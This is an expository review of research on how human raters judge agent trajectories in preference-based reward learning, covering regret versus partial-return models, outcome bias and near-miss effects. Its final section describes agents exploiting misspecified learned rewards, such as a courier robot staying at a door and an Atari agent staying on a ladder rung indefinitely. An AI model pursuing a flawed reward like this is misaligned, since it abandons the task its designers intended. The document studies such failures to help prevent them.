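The van moves one square at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the run. An ordinary road square costs $1 and a brick square costs $2. A coin adds $1, a roadblock subtracts $1, and houses block the way. Knox and colleagues wanted people to spot bad driving easily but struggle to find the best route from most squares. That makes the game a fairly hard test for the regret model, which assumes that raters can recognise the best choice.

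The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They read the instructions, then drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules. They finished with two runs on the map used in the comparisons. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. Besides choosing a clip, they could answer "same" or "can't tell". The analysis leaves out the "can't tell" answers.

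Of the 143 participants, Knox and colleagues dropped 58 who did badly on a test of the rules. They dropped another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 verdicts.

The second filter removed 41% of the people who had passed the test on the rules. Knox and colleagues took the removed people's answers as a sign of carelessness or confusion, which is plausible, but some of them may have been judging by something other than the score. Everyone who remained had avoided the sheep every time, so the data can't show how much weight ordinary raters give to a disaster.

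### How well each model predicted the verdicts

Knox and colleagues measured each model's cross-entropy loss on verdicts they had not used to fit it. The last column below converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the rater's actual answer.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
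| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Flexible mix | 0.55 | 58% |

The flexible mix gives separate weights to the state value at the start of the clip, the partial return, and the state value at the end. Partial return and regret are special cases of it. Regret achieves about four-fifths of the flexible mix's improvement over guessing, and partial return half.

None of the models predicts the verdicts very well, partly because a "same" answer adds at least 0.69 to the loss under any of them, and partly because many of the clips were close in value. Raters were also less sensitive to money than the plain logistic formula assumes. In the flexible mix, a clip with a $1 advantage in partial return has a 58% chance of being preferred, compared with 73% under the plain formula. Christiano's allowance for random answers didn't improve any model's predictions, perhaps because the filters had already removed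 the careless raters.

The weights are more informative than the losses. A dollar that the van could still earn after the clip counted 94% as much as a dollar earned during it, whereas the partial-return model gives it no weight. The starting position had only about half the weight that the regret model requires.

A simpler test supports the same conclusion. Knox and colleagues compared pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by exactly $1, and separately pairs that differed by exactly $2. Within each group, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects, measured by state value, improved more from start to end. This change would make no difference if people only added up rewards. The correlation was about 0.3 (p < 0.0001).

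How much better the regret model fits depends on the choice of clips. Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but it probably also makes the difference in loss larger than it would be for everyday clips.

They also trained policies on the human verdicts. With about 180 verdicts or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, defined as a score above 0.9, where 1 is the best possible. With 90 or fewer, the regret model reached that score more often. On 100 new maps with the same prices, the rewards learned with the regret model did as well or better at every amount of data.

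The partial-return learner did this well only with a second round of data collection, which supplied about a fifth of the verdicts and was meant solely to improve that learner's results. Without that round, it did far worse than random driving, while the regret learner scored 0.999.

Better policies are only weak evidence that a model describes how people judge. The regret learner also beat the partial-return learner in simulations where each learned from a rater who exactly followed the rule that learner assumed, so its advantage doesn't depend on a better match with real raters. The flexible mix predicted people's verdicts best, but its policies were no better than those from the regret model.

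### What three-step clips leave open

The instructions described the goal as making as much money as possible for the van's owner. This gave people a reason to think about where the van was heading, so some of their attention to the future may come from the instructions. Raters of a real robot don't get a price list, and they may not agree on what the robot should achieve.

Nothing in the game happened by chance, so the study can't show whether people forgive a good decision that turns out badly.

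Knox and colleagues didn't test the peak-end rule. Their main analysis compares partial return with regret. The appendices add the flexible mix, the allowance for random answers, and a model that adds the partial return to the state value at the end of the clip. The dataset is public, so anyone could apply the peak-end rule to the same verdicts, but three-step clips would hardly test it. Apart from reaching the destination or a sheep, every step scores between −3 and 0. Suppose the van hits a roadblock on the first step of one clip and on the last step of another, and the other steps are ordinary road. Both clips total −4. Their peak-end scores are −1.5 and −2, which gives only a 62% chance that a rater will prefer the first clip. Reaching a sheep or the destination ends the run, so the large score always comes last and the peak and the end are the same step.

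The peak-end rule has trouble explaining one result. If a van drives towards the destination in one clip and away from it in another, both on ordinary road, every step scores −1 in both clips. The rule then predicts a tie, but people's preferences depended on the van's prospects. People may feel worse about a step in the wrong direction, even when its official score is the same. Their own scores for each moment would then differ from the ones they had learned, and the rule might still describe how they combine them.

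### Attempts to change how people judge

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make raters' choices better fit whichever preference model a learning program assumes. They ran five experiments, each with a control group. Four of the experiments used the delivery game.

In the first experiment, the screen displayed either each clip's partial return, labelled "score", or its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". Nobody told the raters to use these numbers. The method wouldn't work in real training, because calculating the numbers requires already knowing the reward that the program is supposed to learn.

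In the second experiment, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities. They practised on 18 pairs of clips and received feedback on the last 12. They then answered a question that named the quantity, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment tested training and wording together. In the third experiment, people received the same training but then compared clips from a different game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth and most of the prices are different.

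The fourth experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The fifth experiment added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. It kept the question about decision-making and added "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by change in expected return.

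In the table, agreement is the share of verdicts that match the choices of someone who follows the target model without error. The significance column refers to a test on the prediction loss. The last column compares how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving.

| Intervention | Target model | People (influenced / control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, influenced | Significant shift? | Learned reward |
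|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 49% | 75% | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 56% | 76% | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 54% | 76% | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 69% | 75% | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60% | 86% | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
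| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 73% | 73% | No | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 55% | 65% | Yes (p < 0.05) | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 70% | 69% | No | Better |
| New question, with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 68% | 69% | No | Better |
| New question, with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 66% | 61% | No | Mixed |

The control groups are the best evidence of how people judge when nobody tries to influence them. In all four experiments without chance, their verdicts agreed with regret more often than with partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. From the second experiment on, most clips consisted of random moves, so regret's lead doesn't depend on a special selection of pairs. The groups had also seen the "score so far" on screen while they practised, which should, if anything, have pushed them towards partial return.

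The control groups show that people look ahead, but not that they compare the van's choices with the best ones available. From the second experiment on, both clips in a pair began on the same square, so the value of the starting position cancelled out. Someone who adds what the van earned in the clip to a correct estimate of what it can still earn will therefore rank the clips exactly as someone who judges by regret does.

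People could adopt the adding rule when the researchers taught it, but they didn't find it very convincing. In the second experiment, those who learned it rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for those who learned the regret rule. The gap was similar in the third experiment (4.8 compared with 6.6).

Regret training had no effect on verdicts in the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, since these raters found it harder to focus than those who had learned to add. But they rated the difficulty at only 2.4 out of 7 on average. There was also little room for improvement, because the control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time and training in the original game had raised agreement only to 75%.

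The wording of the question had a smaller effect than training. Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by 10 points. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect in either experiment, perhaps because people already considered the quality of decisions when asked which path they preferred. In the game with tunnels, asking which path to start with moved people's preferences significantly towards the regret model, although the researchers had designed that question for a different model.

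Only that last experiment could show whether people judge a decision or its result. The control group agreed with change in expected return 68% of the time and with regret 66% of the time, a difference too small to settle the question.

Several of these results come from very few people. In the later experiments, each person supplied about a tenth of a group's verdicts, so one rater with unusual habits could have a large effect. The significance tests also treated the verdicts as independent, so the p-values are probably too small. The first experiment had more people, but its groups saw different mixes of clips. One of the two clips ended early in 46% of the pairs for the partial-return group, 41% for the regret group and 21% for the control group, so some of the apparent shift may come from the difference in clips.

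The last column of the table needs even more caution, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged it from graphs without a significance test. In two cases the learned reward improved although the verdicts had not measurably moved towards regret. These improvements could easily be chance differences between two groups of nine or ten people. In the one clear failure, people who had learned to add up the rewards did follow the rule, so the problem was probably that few of their clips ended early. A partial-return learner needs such clips to set the zero point of its scale, and the learned rewards improved when the researchers added 50 artificial verdicts about them.

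### Ratings of simulated robots

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had eight people rate clips of two simulated robots. Seven rated Reacher, an arm that has to bring its tip to a red target and keep it there, and six rated Hopper, a single leg that has to hop forward without falling. The Reacher clips lasted 50 steps. The Hopper clips lasted up to 200, because 50 steps were too few to judge.

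The raters chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 grades. They often gave different grades to clips with similar total scores under the simulator's own reward. If people added up the simulator's rewards without error, this would happen only near the boundary between two grades. People may grade inconsistently, care about things the simulator's reward leaves out, or combine the moments in some way other than adding them, among other possible reasons. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

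The instructions also gave people part of a combining rule. The Reacher instructions ranked staying near the target throughout the clip above reaching it several times, and that above reaching it once and leaving. The Hopper instructions put an immediate fall at the bottom and several hops in a row at the top. A Hopper clip also stops soon after a fall, so a bad run has a bad worst moment, a bad ending, a short duration and a low total. Most of the rules would therefore predict much the same Hopper ratings.

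Kharyal and colleagues used the ratings to test a new learning method, R4. It repeatedly draws one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by their predicted total reward, and adjusts the predicted reward until the ranking matches the grades. R4 does not need the fixed boundaries between grades that White and colleagues' method uses. With human ratings, Hopper policies trained by R4 averaged a score of 1,410, compared with 724 for White's method. R4 also did better on Reacher.

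Both methods assume that a rating reflects a sum of step rewards, so R4's success isn't evidence for one account of the rater over another. R4 also discounts later steps rather than giving the end extra weight. With a discount of 0.99 per step, for example, the last step of a 200-step clip would count 14% as much as the first. R4 nevertheless did almost as well on Reacher with human ratings as with simulated ratings that followed the total score exactly. This suggests that people's ratings were close enough to a sum to train a reaching arm, in a task where no single moment is disastrous.

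The dataset is public and records the state and action at every step. For Reacher, someone could calculate how good each moment was and check whether the worst or last moment helps predict the grade once the total is known. With seven raters, this would be a small study, but it would need no new data.

### Conversations and searches

As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, most language model training treats a reply as a single step, which removes most of the difference between the preference models. The models differ again when people judge a whole conversation or a long search. The judge is then a user who went through the episode, so studies of these judgements fall between the pain experiments and the robot ratings.

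There is evidence that the end of a web search session matters to how people judge it. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) describes a laboratory study of people working on complex search tasks. Their satisfaction with a whole session was most closely related to the last query. The average or highest usefulness of the pages they opened was a good guide to their satisfaction with a single query. *Investigating Reference Dependence Effects on User Search Interaction and Satisfaction* (2020) used three datasets with 1,840 search sessions in total and found that both the peak and the end significantly affected satisfaction with a session.

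The last query in a search, however, is usually where people find what they wanted or give up, so someone who cared only about success would also give it a lot of weight. They would do the same for the highest usefulness, since one good page can answer a question. Safe driving is different, because one excellent manoeuvre doesn't make up for running someone over.

Studies of conversations with digital assistants give reasons to doubt that people judge a whole conversation by averaging its turns. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) describes a failed dialogue that received the lowest overall rating, 1.0, although its turns averaged 3.7. One example can't show how common this is, but it shows that a conversation can be useless even when its replies are acceptable. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*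 (2026) argues more generally that results for a whole conversation can dilute the few turns that decide whether the user is satisfied.

Researchers who want to predict satisfaction often combine several of these features. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), ten people pursued 40 goals with a commercial assistant and gave 1,042 ratings of whole dialogues, from 1 to 5. The prediction model used details of the last turn, statistics about the whole dialogue and the average estimated rating of the turns. Using the end and the average together is sensible for prediction, but it doesn't by itself show which of them people rely on.

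### A test of all three accounts

None of these studies compares partial return, regret and the peak-end rule as models of how people judge an agent. The delivery experiments leave out the peak-end rule, and the search studies leave out regret. A direct test would need pairs of runs on which the three models disagree, and four kinds of pair would be enough. In the examples below, each run is a complete ten-step drive with no randomness, and the best possible drive scores 10 unless the danger is unavoidable. The percentages come from the logistic formula.

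| Pair | Preferred drive, if any | Partial return | Regret | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger halfway or at the end (Drives 1 and 2) | Danger halfway | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| Many dull steps or one dangerous one (Drives 4 and 1) | Dull steps | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| Same scores, danger unavoidable or the driver's fault | Unavoidable | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Danger for one step or for three | One step | Over 99% | Over 99% | 50% |

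The first two pairs test the effects of the end and the worst moment separately. Drive 4 is the one that alternates between 0 and +1. The third pair uses Drive 1's scores twice. In one version the driver causes the brush with the pedestrian by looking away, and in the other the pedestrian steps out too late for any driver to stop. The fourth pair tests whether people neglect how long a danger lasts.

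The hardest part would be establishing the moment scores. Researchers could teach participants the scores, as in the delivery game, but people may not feel that a brush with a pedestrian is worth exactly −4. Researchers could instead ask people to score each step of a realistic drive. A separate group should rate the whole drive, because the television experiments suggest that scoring a recording continuously changes the overall rating. Step scores could also be a problem in the third pair, since anyone who sees the driver look away may give that step a lower score. The two versions would then no longer have equal totals, and a rater who adds up the scores would also prefer the unavoidable accident. Running the experiment with both methods would help, since each avoids the other's main weakness.

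The analysis could extend Knox's flexible mix, which already weighs the start, the partial return and the end value, by adding the scores of the worst and last moments. This would put all three accounts into one formula. If people only add up the moments, both new weights should be close to zero. The data should also allow a separate estimate for each rater, since people in the study of written discomfort ratings clearly followed different rules.

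The test would need far more people than the influence experiments had. If a point in these drives mattered as much as a dollar did in the delivery game, and all raters followed the peak-end rule, they would prefer Drive 1 to Drive 2 about 70% of the time, well below the 92% in the table. If only a fifth of raters followed the rule and the rest had no preference, Drive 1 would be preferred 54% of the time. Distinguishing 54% from 50% with reasonable confidence would take about 1,200 raters who each answered once.

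The instructions could change the result, so they should tell some raters that the driver will never drive again, to rule out extrapolation. They should also tell all raters whether their answers will train a machine, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training one. The clips should range from a couple of seconds to several minutes, because preference data contain many short clips, while the evidence for the peak-end rule comes mostly from longer episodes.

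## Whether raters punish danger that did no harm

Most dangerous driving ends without a crash, so most clips of it show a driver who was lucky. Nothing in Knox and colleagues' game happened by chance, so the van could not avoid a crash through luck. When chance plays a part, a bad decision can lead to a good result, and the rating depends on whether the rater judges the decision or the result.

### One overtaking move

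Suppose a car can stay in its lane, which scores 0, or overtake on a bend. Overtaking scores 2 if it succeeds and −100 if the car crashes, which has a one-in-ten chance of happening. Its expected score is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2, so staying in lane is the better choice, and overtaking has a regret of 8.2 whether or not the car crashes.

Suppose also that the move takes three steps and the gain comes at the third, when the car is back in its lane with a clear road ahead. The rater scores the second step 0 if they notice nothing alarming and −6 if they see an oncoming car.

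| Account | Lucky escape, rater calm | Lucky escape, rater frightened | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | +2 | −4 | −100 |
| Change in expected return | +2 | −4 | −100 |
| Peak-end, equal weights | +2 | −2 | −100 |
| Minus the regret | −8.2 | −14.2 | −8.2 |

The −14.2 is based on the assumption that every such move would frighten this rater, which adds 6 to the move's regret. Under the logistic formula, a calm rater who adds up the moments prefers the lucky overtaking to staying in lane 88% of the time, while a calm rater who judges by regret prefers it about once in 3,600 comparisons.

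When a risky moment frightens raters, they score that moment lower, which lowers the overall score under every account of how they combine moments. A rater who adds up the moment scores can therefore still judge a dangerous overtaking harshly when it happened to do no harm. If they gave the second step −10, the expected loss from a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, the total would be −8. But they would have to notice the risk and mark the driver down for it at that step, since the rest of the clip looks fine.

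The regret account also depends on what the rater notices. A rater who puts the chance of a crash at 1% will give overtaking an expected score of +0.98 and regard staying in lane as the mistake. Overtaking breaks even at a crash risk of about 2%.

### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested for outcome bias, which is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when you know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In the first of five experiments, 20 students read about medical decisions and rated the quality of the thinking behind them from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with heart pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The students saw several versions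 of the case, which differed in who made the decision and whether the man survived.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

| Study | Who chose surgery | Rating if it succeeded | Rating if it failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
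| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

In the newer study, the differences are 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, large effects by the standards of psychology. The 1988 figures were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two designs aren't strictly comparable, and 20 students are too few for a precise estimate.

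Readers of a medical case may suspect that the doctor knew more than the description includes. Baron and Hershey therefore also asked 40 students to rate decisions about gambles on a fair roulette wheel, using a scale from −30 to 30. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

The result of the option he turned down also affected the ratings. Taking the safe $200 scored 15.1 when the wheel would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300. These students compared the choice with its alternative, as the regret account requires, but their ratings depended on how the alternative turned out as well as on what it was worth beforehand. If people rate driving the same way, they may mark down a car for waiting behind a lorry once they see that the road ahead was empty.

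The bias remains when people are asked about the person instead of the decision. In another experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate had twice chosen a deck of cards on behalf of them both, and that each of them would win $20 if the next card was red. They then said whether they would let the classmate choose again. Of the 56 who read about two wins, 18 became more willing and one became less willing. Of the 55 who read about two losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. Some of the classmates who lost had even made the better choices, because they had abandoned a deck of unknown composition after it produced a black card.

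Baron and Hershey accept, though, that a bad result is evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Someone who watches a clip is usually in that position, because the clip doesn't show the odds of a crash. But a crash is much more informative than an escape. If a rater thinks the risk on the bend is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, their average estimate is 5.5%. That estimate should rise to 9.2% after a crash, but fall only to 5.3% after one safe overtaking. The rater therefore has a good reason to punish the crash and hardly any reason to find the escape reassuring.

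The bypass studies can't show whether a good result reassures people. As Aiyer and colleagues point out, neither study included people who read the case without learning the result, so a success may raise the rating or a failure may lower it. If only failures have an effect, people rate a risky decision that happened to turn out well just as they would have without knowing the result.

### What people make of a lucky escape

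The bypass was arguably a reasonable gamble, but the overtaking is a mistake however it ends. Baron and Hershey describe a closer parallel, a 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb. Nurses read about lapses by other nurses, such as leaving a bed rail down, and read that the patient either fell or came to no harm. The outcome affected how responsible they held the nurse for what happened and how likely they thought that outcome had been. The effect on perceived likelihood may have been reasonable, because a fall suggests that the patient was restless or confused.

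In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. People rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. Professional experience with risky projects evidently didn't prevent this. Luck had saved the mission in the near miss, so someone who judged only the decisions would have had little reason to rate the manager so differently after a failure.

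In later experiments, Dillon and Tinsley tested how near misses affect people's own choices. Participants planned the daily operations of a simulated space mission using estimates of wheel damage. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A rater could likewise know that overtaking on a bend is risky and still not feel that a particular instance was dangerous.

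Hurricane studies include the comparison missing from the bypass studies. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) compared people who read about an earlier near miss that did no damage, people who read about a near miss with conspicuous bad consequences, and people who read about neither. Those who read about the harmless near miss were less likely to take protective measures than either of the other groups, so a harmless near miss can make people feel safer than if they had read about no near miss. They were also more optimistic, which partly explained their choices, but their general appetite for risk was unchanged.

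The effect also appears outside the laboratory and among people who aren't students. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports similar behaviour among professional risk experts and the general public, in studies of floods and hurricanes. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 on people who escaped flood damage by luck and later let their insurance lapse.

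Some near misses do alarm people. On PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which make a system look robust, from "vulnerable" ones, which make it look fragile. People can interpret the same event either way. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents may conclude that the threat was exaggerated or that they nearly died.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested how people's view of a near miss affects their decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants ranged from novices to people with expertise in the hazard. When people saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated later danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster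 that almost happened countered this effect, and people took more precautions.

One of Baron and Hershey's explanations for outcome bias fits this pattern. They suggested that a death on the operating table draws attention to the risk of surgery, which was there all along, while a recovery draws attention to the benefits. To test this, they asked students to rate the importance of arguments for and against each decision. Good results made the arguments for surgery seem more important when a physician chose it, but not when the patient did, so attention can be only part of the explanation.

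Most of the near-miss experiments concern risks to the participants themselves or to something they manage. The experiment in which people rated a project manager is closest to what a rater does, but those people read a description of what had nearly gone wrong. Someone watching a clip has to spot the danger unaided, so they are probably less likely to see the event as a disaster that almost happened.

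### When people set the result aside

Many judgements show no outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, each student rated both the successful and the failed version of a case, with other cases in between. The two ratings were equal in 46% of these pairs. In another experiment, 29 students also predicted how competent the physician would be in future, and those predictions were equal in 62% of pairs. But many students in the first experiment said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so some of the equal ratings may come from a wish to look consistent. When the two ratings differed, the successful version got the higher one nearly five times as often as the failed version.

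People can believe that results shouldn't count and still be influenced by them. After the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether they had considered the result and whether they should have. Seven said they shouldn't have, but as a group those seven still showed a significant bias. Four of the eight said they hadn't considered it, but all four had rated successes higher than failures, by 0.29 to 1.43 points on the seven-point scale.

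Online raters may not believe that they should ignore the result. In Aiyer and colleagues' study, only 44 of about 700 people said that they should, and the rest thought that they should consider it or weren't sure. Those 44 still rated successes higher than failures, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Most such raters would therefore have to give up a standard they regard as correct if they were told to judge the decision alone, and the instruction would need to include a reason.

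Drawing attention to the decision-maker's reasons may work better. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and others, in which people showed less outcome bias after the researchers emphasized the decision-maker's intentions. Raters seldom see any intentions when they judge a robot or a car, though a language model's written reasoning might sometimes supply them.

The nearest evidence for artificial agents comes from the delivery game with tunnels, in which asking about better decision-making made no significant difference. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had ten people per group, so they could easily have missed a moderate outcome bias.

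### A warning, nothing or praise

If a hundred clips each show a driver overtaking on the same blind bend, with the one-in-ten crash risk from the example, about ten will end in a crash. In perhaps another five, the driver will meet an oncoming car and squeeze past, and in the remaining 85 the driver will meet nobody. All hundred drivers make the same mistake, but a viewer could recognise a near miss in only five of the clips.

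The rater will probably score the 85 uneventful clips in favour of overtaking, because they show a car getting past a slower one without harm. If the rater is calm about those 85 and gives the five close calls −6 for the fright, the overtaking car beats one that stays in its lane in about 75 of the hundred comparisons. This is true whether the rater adds up the moments or goes by the peak and the end. Only a rater who understands the bend and judges the decision itself will consistently prefer the cautious car.

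How raters judge the five close calls depends on how the incidents look. If the oncoming driver brakes hard and sounds the horn, the rater is likely to think that a crash almost happened, and the verdict should serve as a warning. If the car slips smoothly back into its lane, the same gap may look like skilful driving. The near-miss studies suggest that people could then rate the escape as a success. This would be a particular problem with skilled agents, because good control can make a reckless choice look safe.

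A risk that gains nothing may not affect raters' verdicts. For example, a driver who looks at a phone for two seconds on an empty road arrives no sooner than an attentive one. If the camera shows only the road, the two clips are identical and the rater can only call a tie. Even if the camera shows the driver, a rater who judges only by the result has no reason to prefer either clip.

Raters may also grow more tolerant as they watch more risky actions end safely. Some of that tolerance is reasonable. After twenty safe overtakings in a row, the rater who gave even odds to a risk of 1% or 10% should lower the estimate from 5.5% to 2.2%, still just above the level at which overtaking breaks even. But if the true risk is 10%, a run of twenty without a crash happens by luck about one time in eight, and it happens every time if someone has removed the crashes from the set of clips.

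## What a wrong model of the rater does to the learned reward

Most learning programs are built on the assumption that raters judge a trajectory by adding up how good each step is. If raters judge some other way, the program still finds the step scores that best fit their verdicts and trains the agent on them, without any warning. The harm depends on which rule the raters follow and on the task.

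### Raters who judge by regret

Regret adds up over steps, so a program that assumes a rating is the sum of step scores can fit these raters perfectly by scoring each step as minus its regret. Researchers call this score the advantage. In Drive 1, it is −5 for looking away at step 3 and 0 for everything else, including the brush with the pedestrian.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that if a program uses these scores as a reward and the scores are exact, the agent behaves as it should. In every state, the best actions score 0 and all others score less, so the agent can reach the highest possible total, 0, only by taking a best action every time. The agent can also learn faster, because the penalty comes as soon as it makes a mistake. Across 100 simulated grids, a standard algorithm learned faster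 from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

Like the regret model itself, this guarantee holds only in the environment the raters were judging. If the car from Drive 1 later drives on ice, where an attentive driver can also slide into a pedestrian, the learned reward does not penalize the slide.

Even in the original world, the scores are estimates, and comparisons of equally long segments don't determine their overall level. If every score is slightly too high, faultless driving gets, say, 0.1 a step instead of 0, and the car gets a higher total by circling the block forever than by arriving. The car can get a higher total by crashing early if every score is too low, as it can when raters add up the scores of individual steps.

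Knox and colleagues tested how often this matters by comparing two agents that used the same learned scores. One treated the scores as a reward and planned ahead to collect the highest total. The other took the highest-scoring action in each state, which is the right way to use an advantage and isn't affected by the overall level of the scores. In 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, the two agents performed differently in only 75. Knox and colleagues had predicted which agent would do better, using the best total score the first agent could get by going round a loop. If that total is positive, the first agent never finishes, and if it is negative, it always does. The prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both agents did nearly as well as possible.

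The remedy is again to include segments that end early and score the time afterwards as zero. In 30 larger grids, this moved the score of the best action in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking advantage for reward isn't ruinous on average, which may explain why the usual method works so well with people who don't judge by adding up rewards. But they warn against relying on it, because an arbitrary bias for or against ending the run remains common.

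Chat models have largely avoided the problem because the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems trained them to maximize the score of each reply separately. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but it is correct if they are advantages. The overall level of the scores would matter again if developers started adding them up over many turns.

### Raters who add what they expect to follow

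The outcome can be much worse when raters judge by bootstrapped return, the sum of a trajectory's rewards plus an estimate of what will come next. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove this with a three-state example. The first state has a reward of 0, the second −1, and the third a large reward. The agent can reach the third state only through the second, and then returns to the first, where it usually has to wait a long time.

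A courier robot, for example, earns nothing between jobs and has a 1% chance at each step of reaching a customer's door. It loses 1 point for each step it stands at the door, because it blocks the pavement. It can stay there or hand over the parcel, which earns 100 points. A robot that always hands over the parcel completes a delivery about every 102 steps and averages 0.97 points a step. The worst policy is to go to a door and stay there, which averages −1 point a step.

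Because the task never ends, Marklund and colleagues measure state values relative to the long-run average. The last column below shows a learned reward that is 95% true reward and 5% state value.

| State | True reward | State value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between jobs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the door | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Handing over the parcel | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

Under the learned reward, a robot that makes deliveries averages 1.02 a step, while one that stays at the door gets 3.9. Training would therefore produce the worst policy, which is to stay at the door. With these numbers, a share of state value just over 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, however small that share is, the worst policy becomes the best one under the learned reward if the final reward is large enough and the opportunity to earn it is rare enough.

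They also show how state value gets into the learned reward. Suppose a rater compares two single steps that start from the same state and lead to different ones. Both steps have the same reward at the start, so the rater's choice depends only on the values of the two states that follow. A program that assumes the rater is comparing sums of reward can explain the choice only by giving those states different rewards. With unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the reward it learns equals the state value, apart from a constant. The courier would then stay at the door even if a delivery were worth only slightly more than 1 point. Longer clips contain more true reward, so the program learns a mixture of reward and state value from them.

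Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and others, in which an agent learned Atari games from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward included credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients start by resisting a compulsion for a minute or so, then for longer. If the learned reward includes credit for those first short periods, and a cured patient leaves, the AI gets the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever.

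The choice of clips can also distort the learned reward. Marklund and Van Roy describe two actions in the same state, one worth 0 and the other 0.5. The rater expects a future worth +1 if the clip ends in a good place and −1 if it ends in a bad one. If the worse action usually appears in clips with good endings and the better action in clips with bad endings, the rater sees totals of 1 and −0.5, and the program ranks the worse action higher, even when the rater's expectations are correct. For driving, this could happen if clips of cars pushing into a gap tended to stop on an open road, while clips of cars waiting tended to stop behind a lorry.

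### Why one mistake is mild and the other severe

The results for regret and bootstrapped return differ, even though both kinds of rater look ahead, because only regret subtracts the value of the starting state. For the courier at the door, staying has a regret of 1.97 at every step and moving on has none, so a program that learns from regret gives the robot no reason to stay. A rater who doesn't subtract the starting state's value gives credit for being in a promising position, and the robot can collect that credit repeatedly without making progress.

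Real people are somewhere in between, since those in the delivery game gave the start only about half the weight that regret requires. If the other half ends up in the learned reward, that is far more than the 2% that ruins the courier. Programs that assumed a sum still learned to drive well in that game when they had enough clips that ended early, perhaps partly because their rewards depended on a few features, such as coins and rough road, and could not directly give credit for being near the destination.

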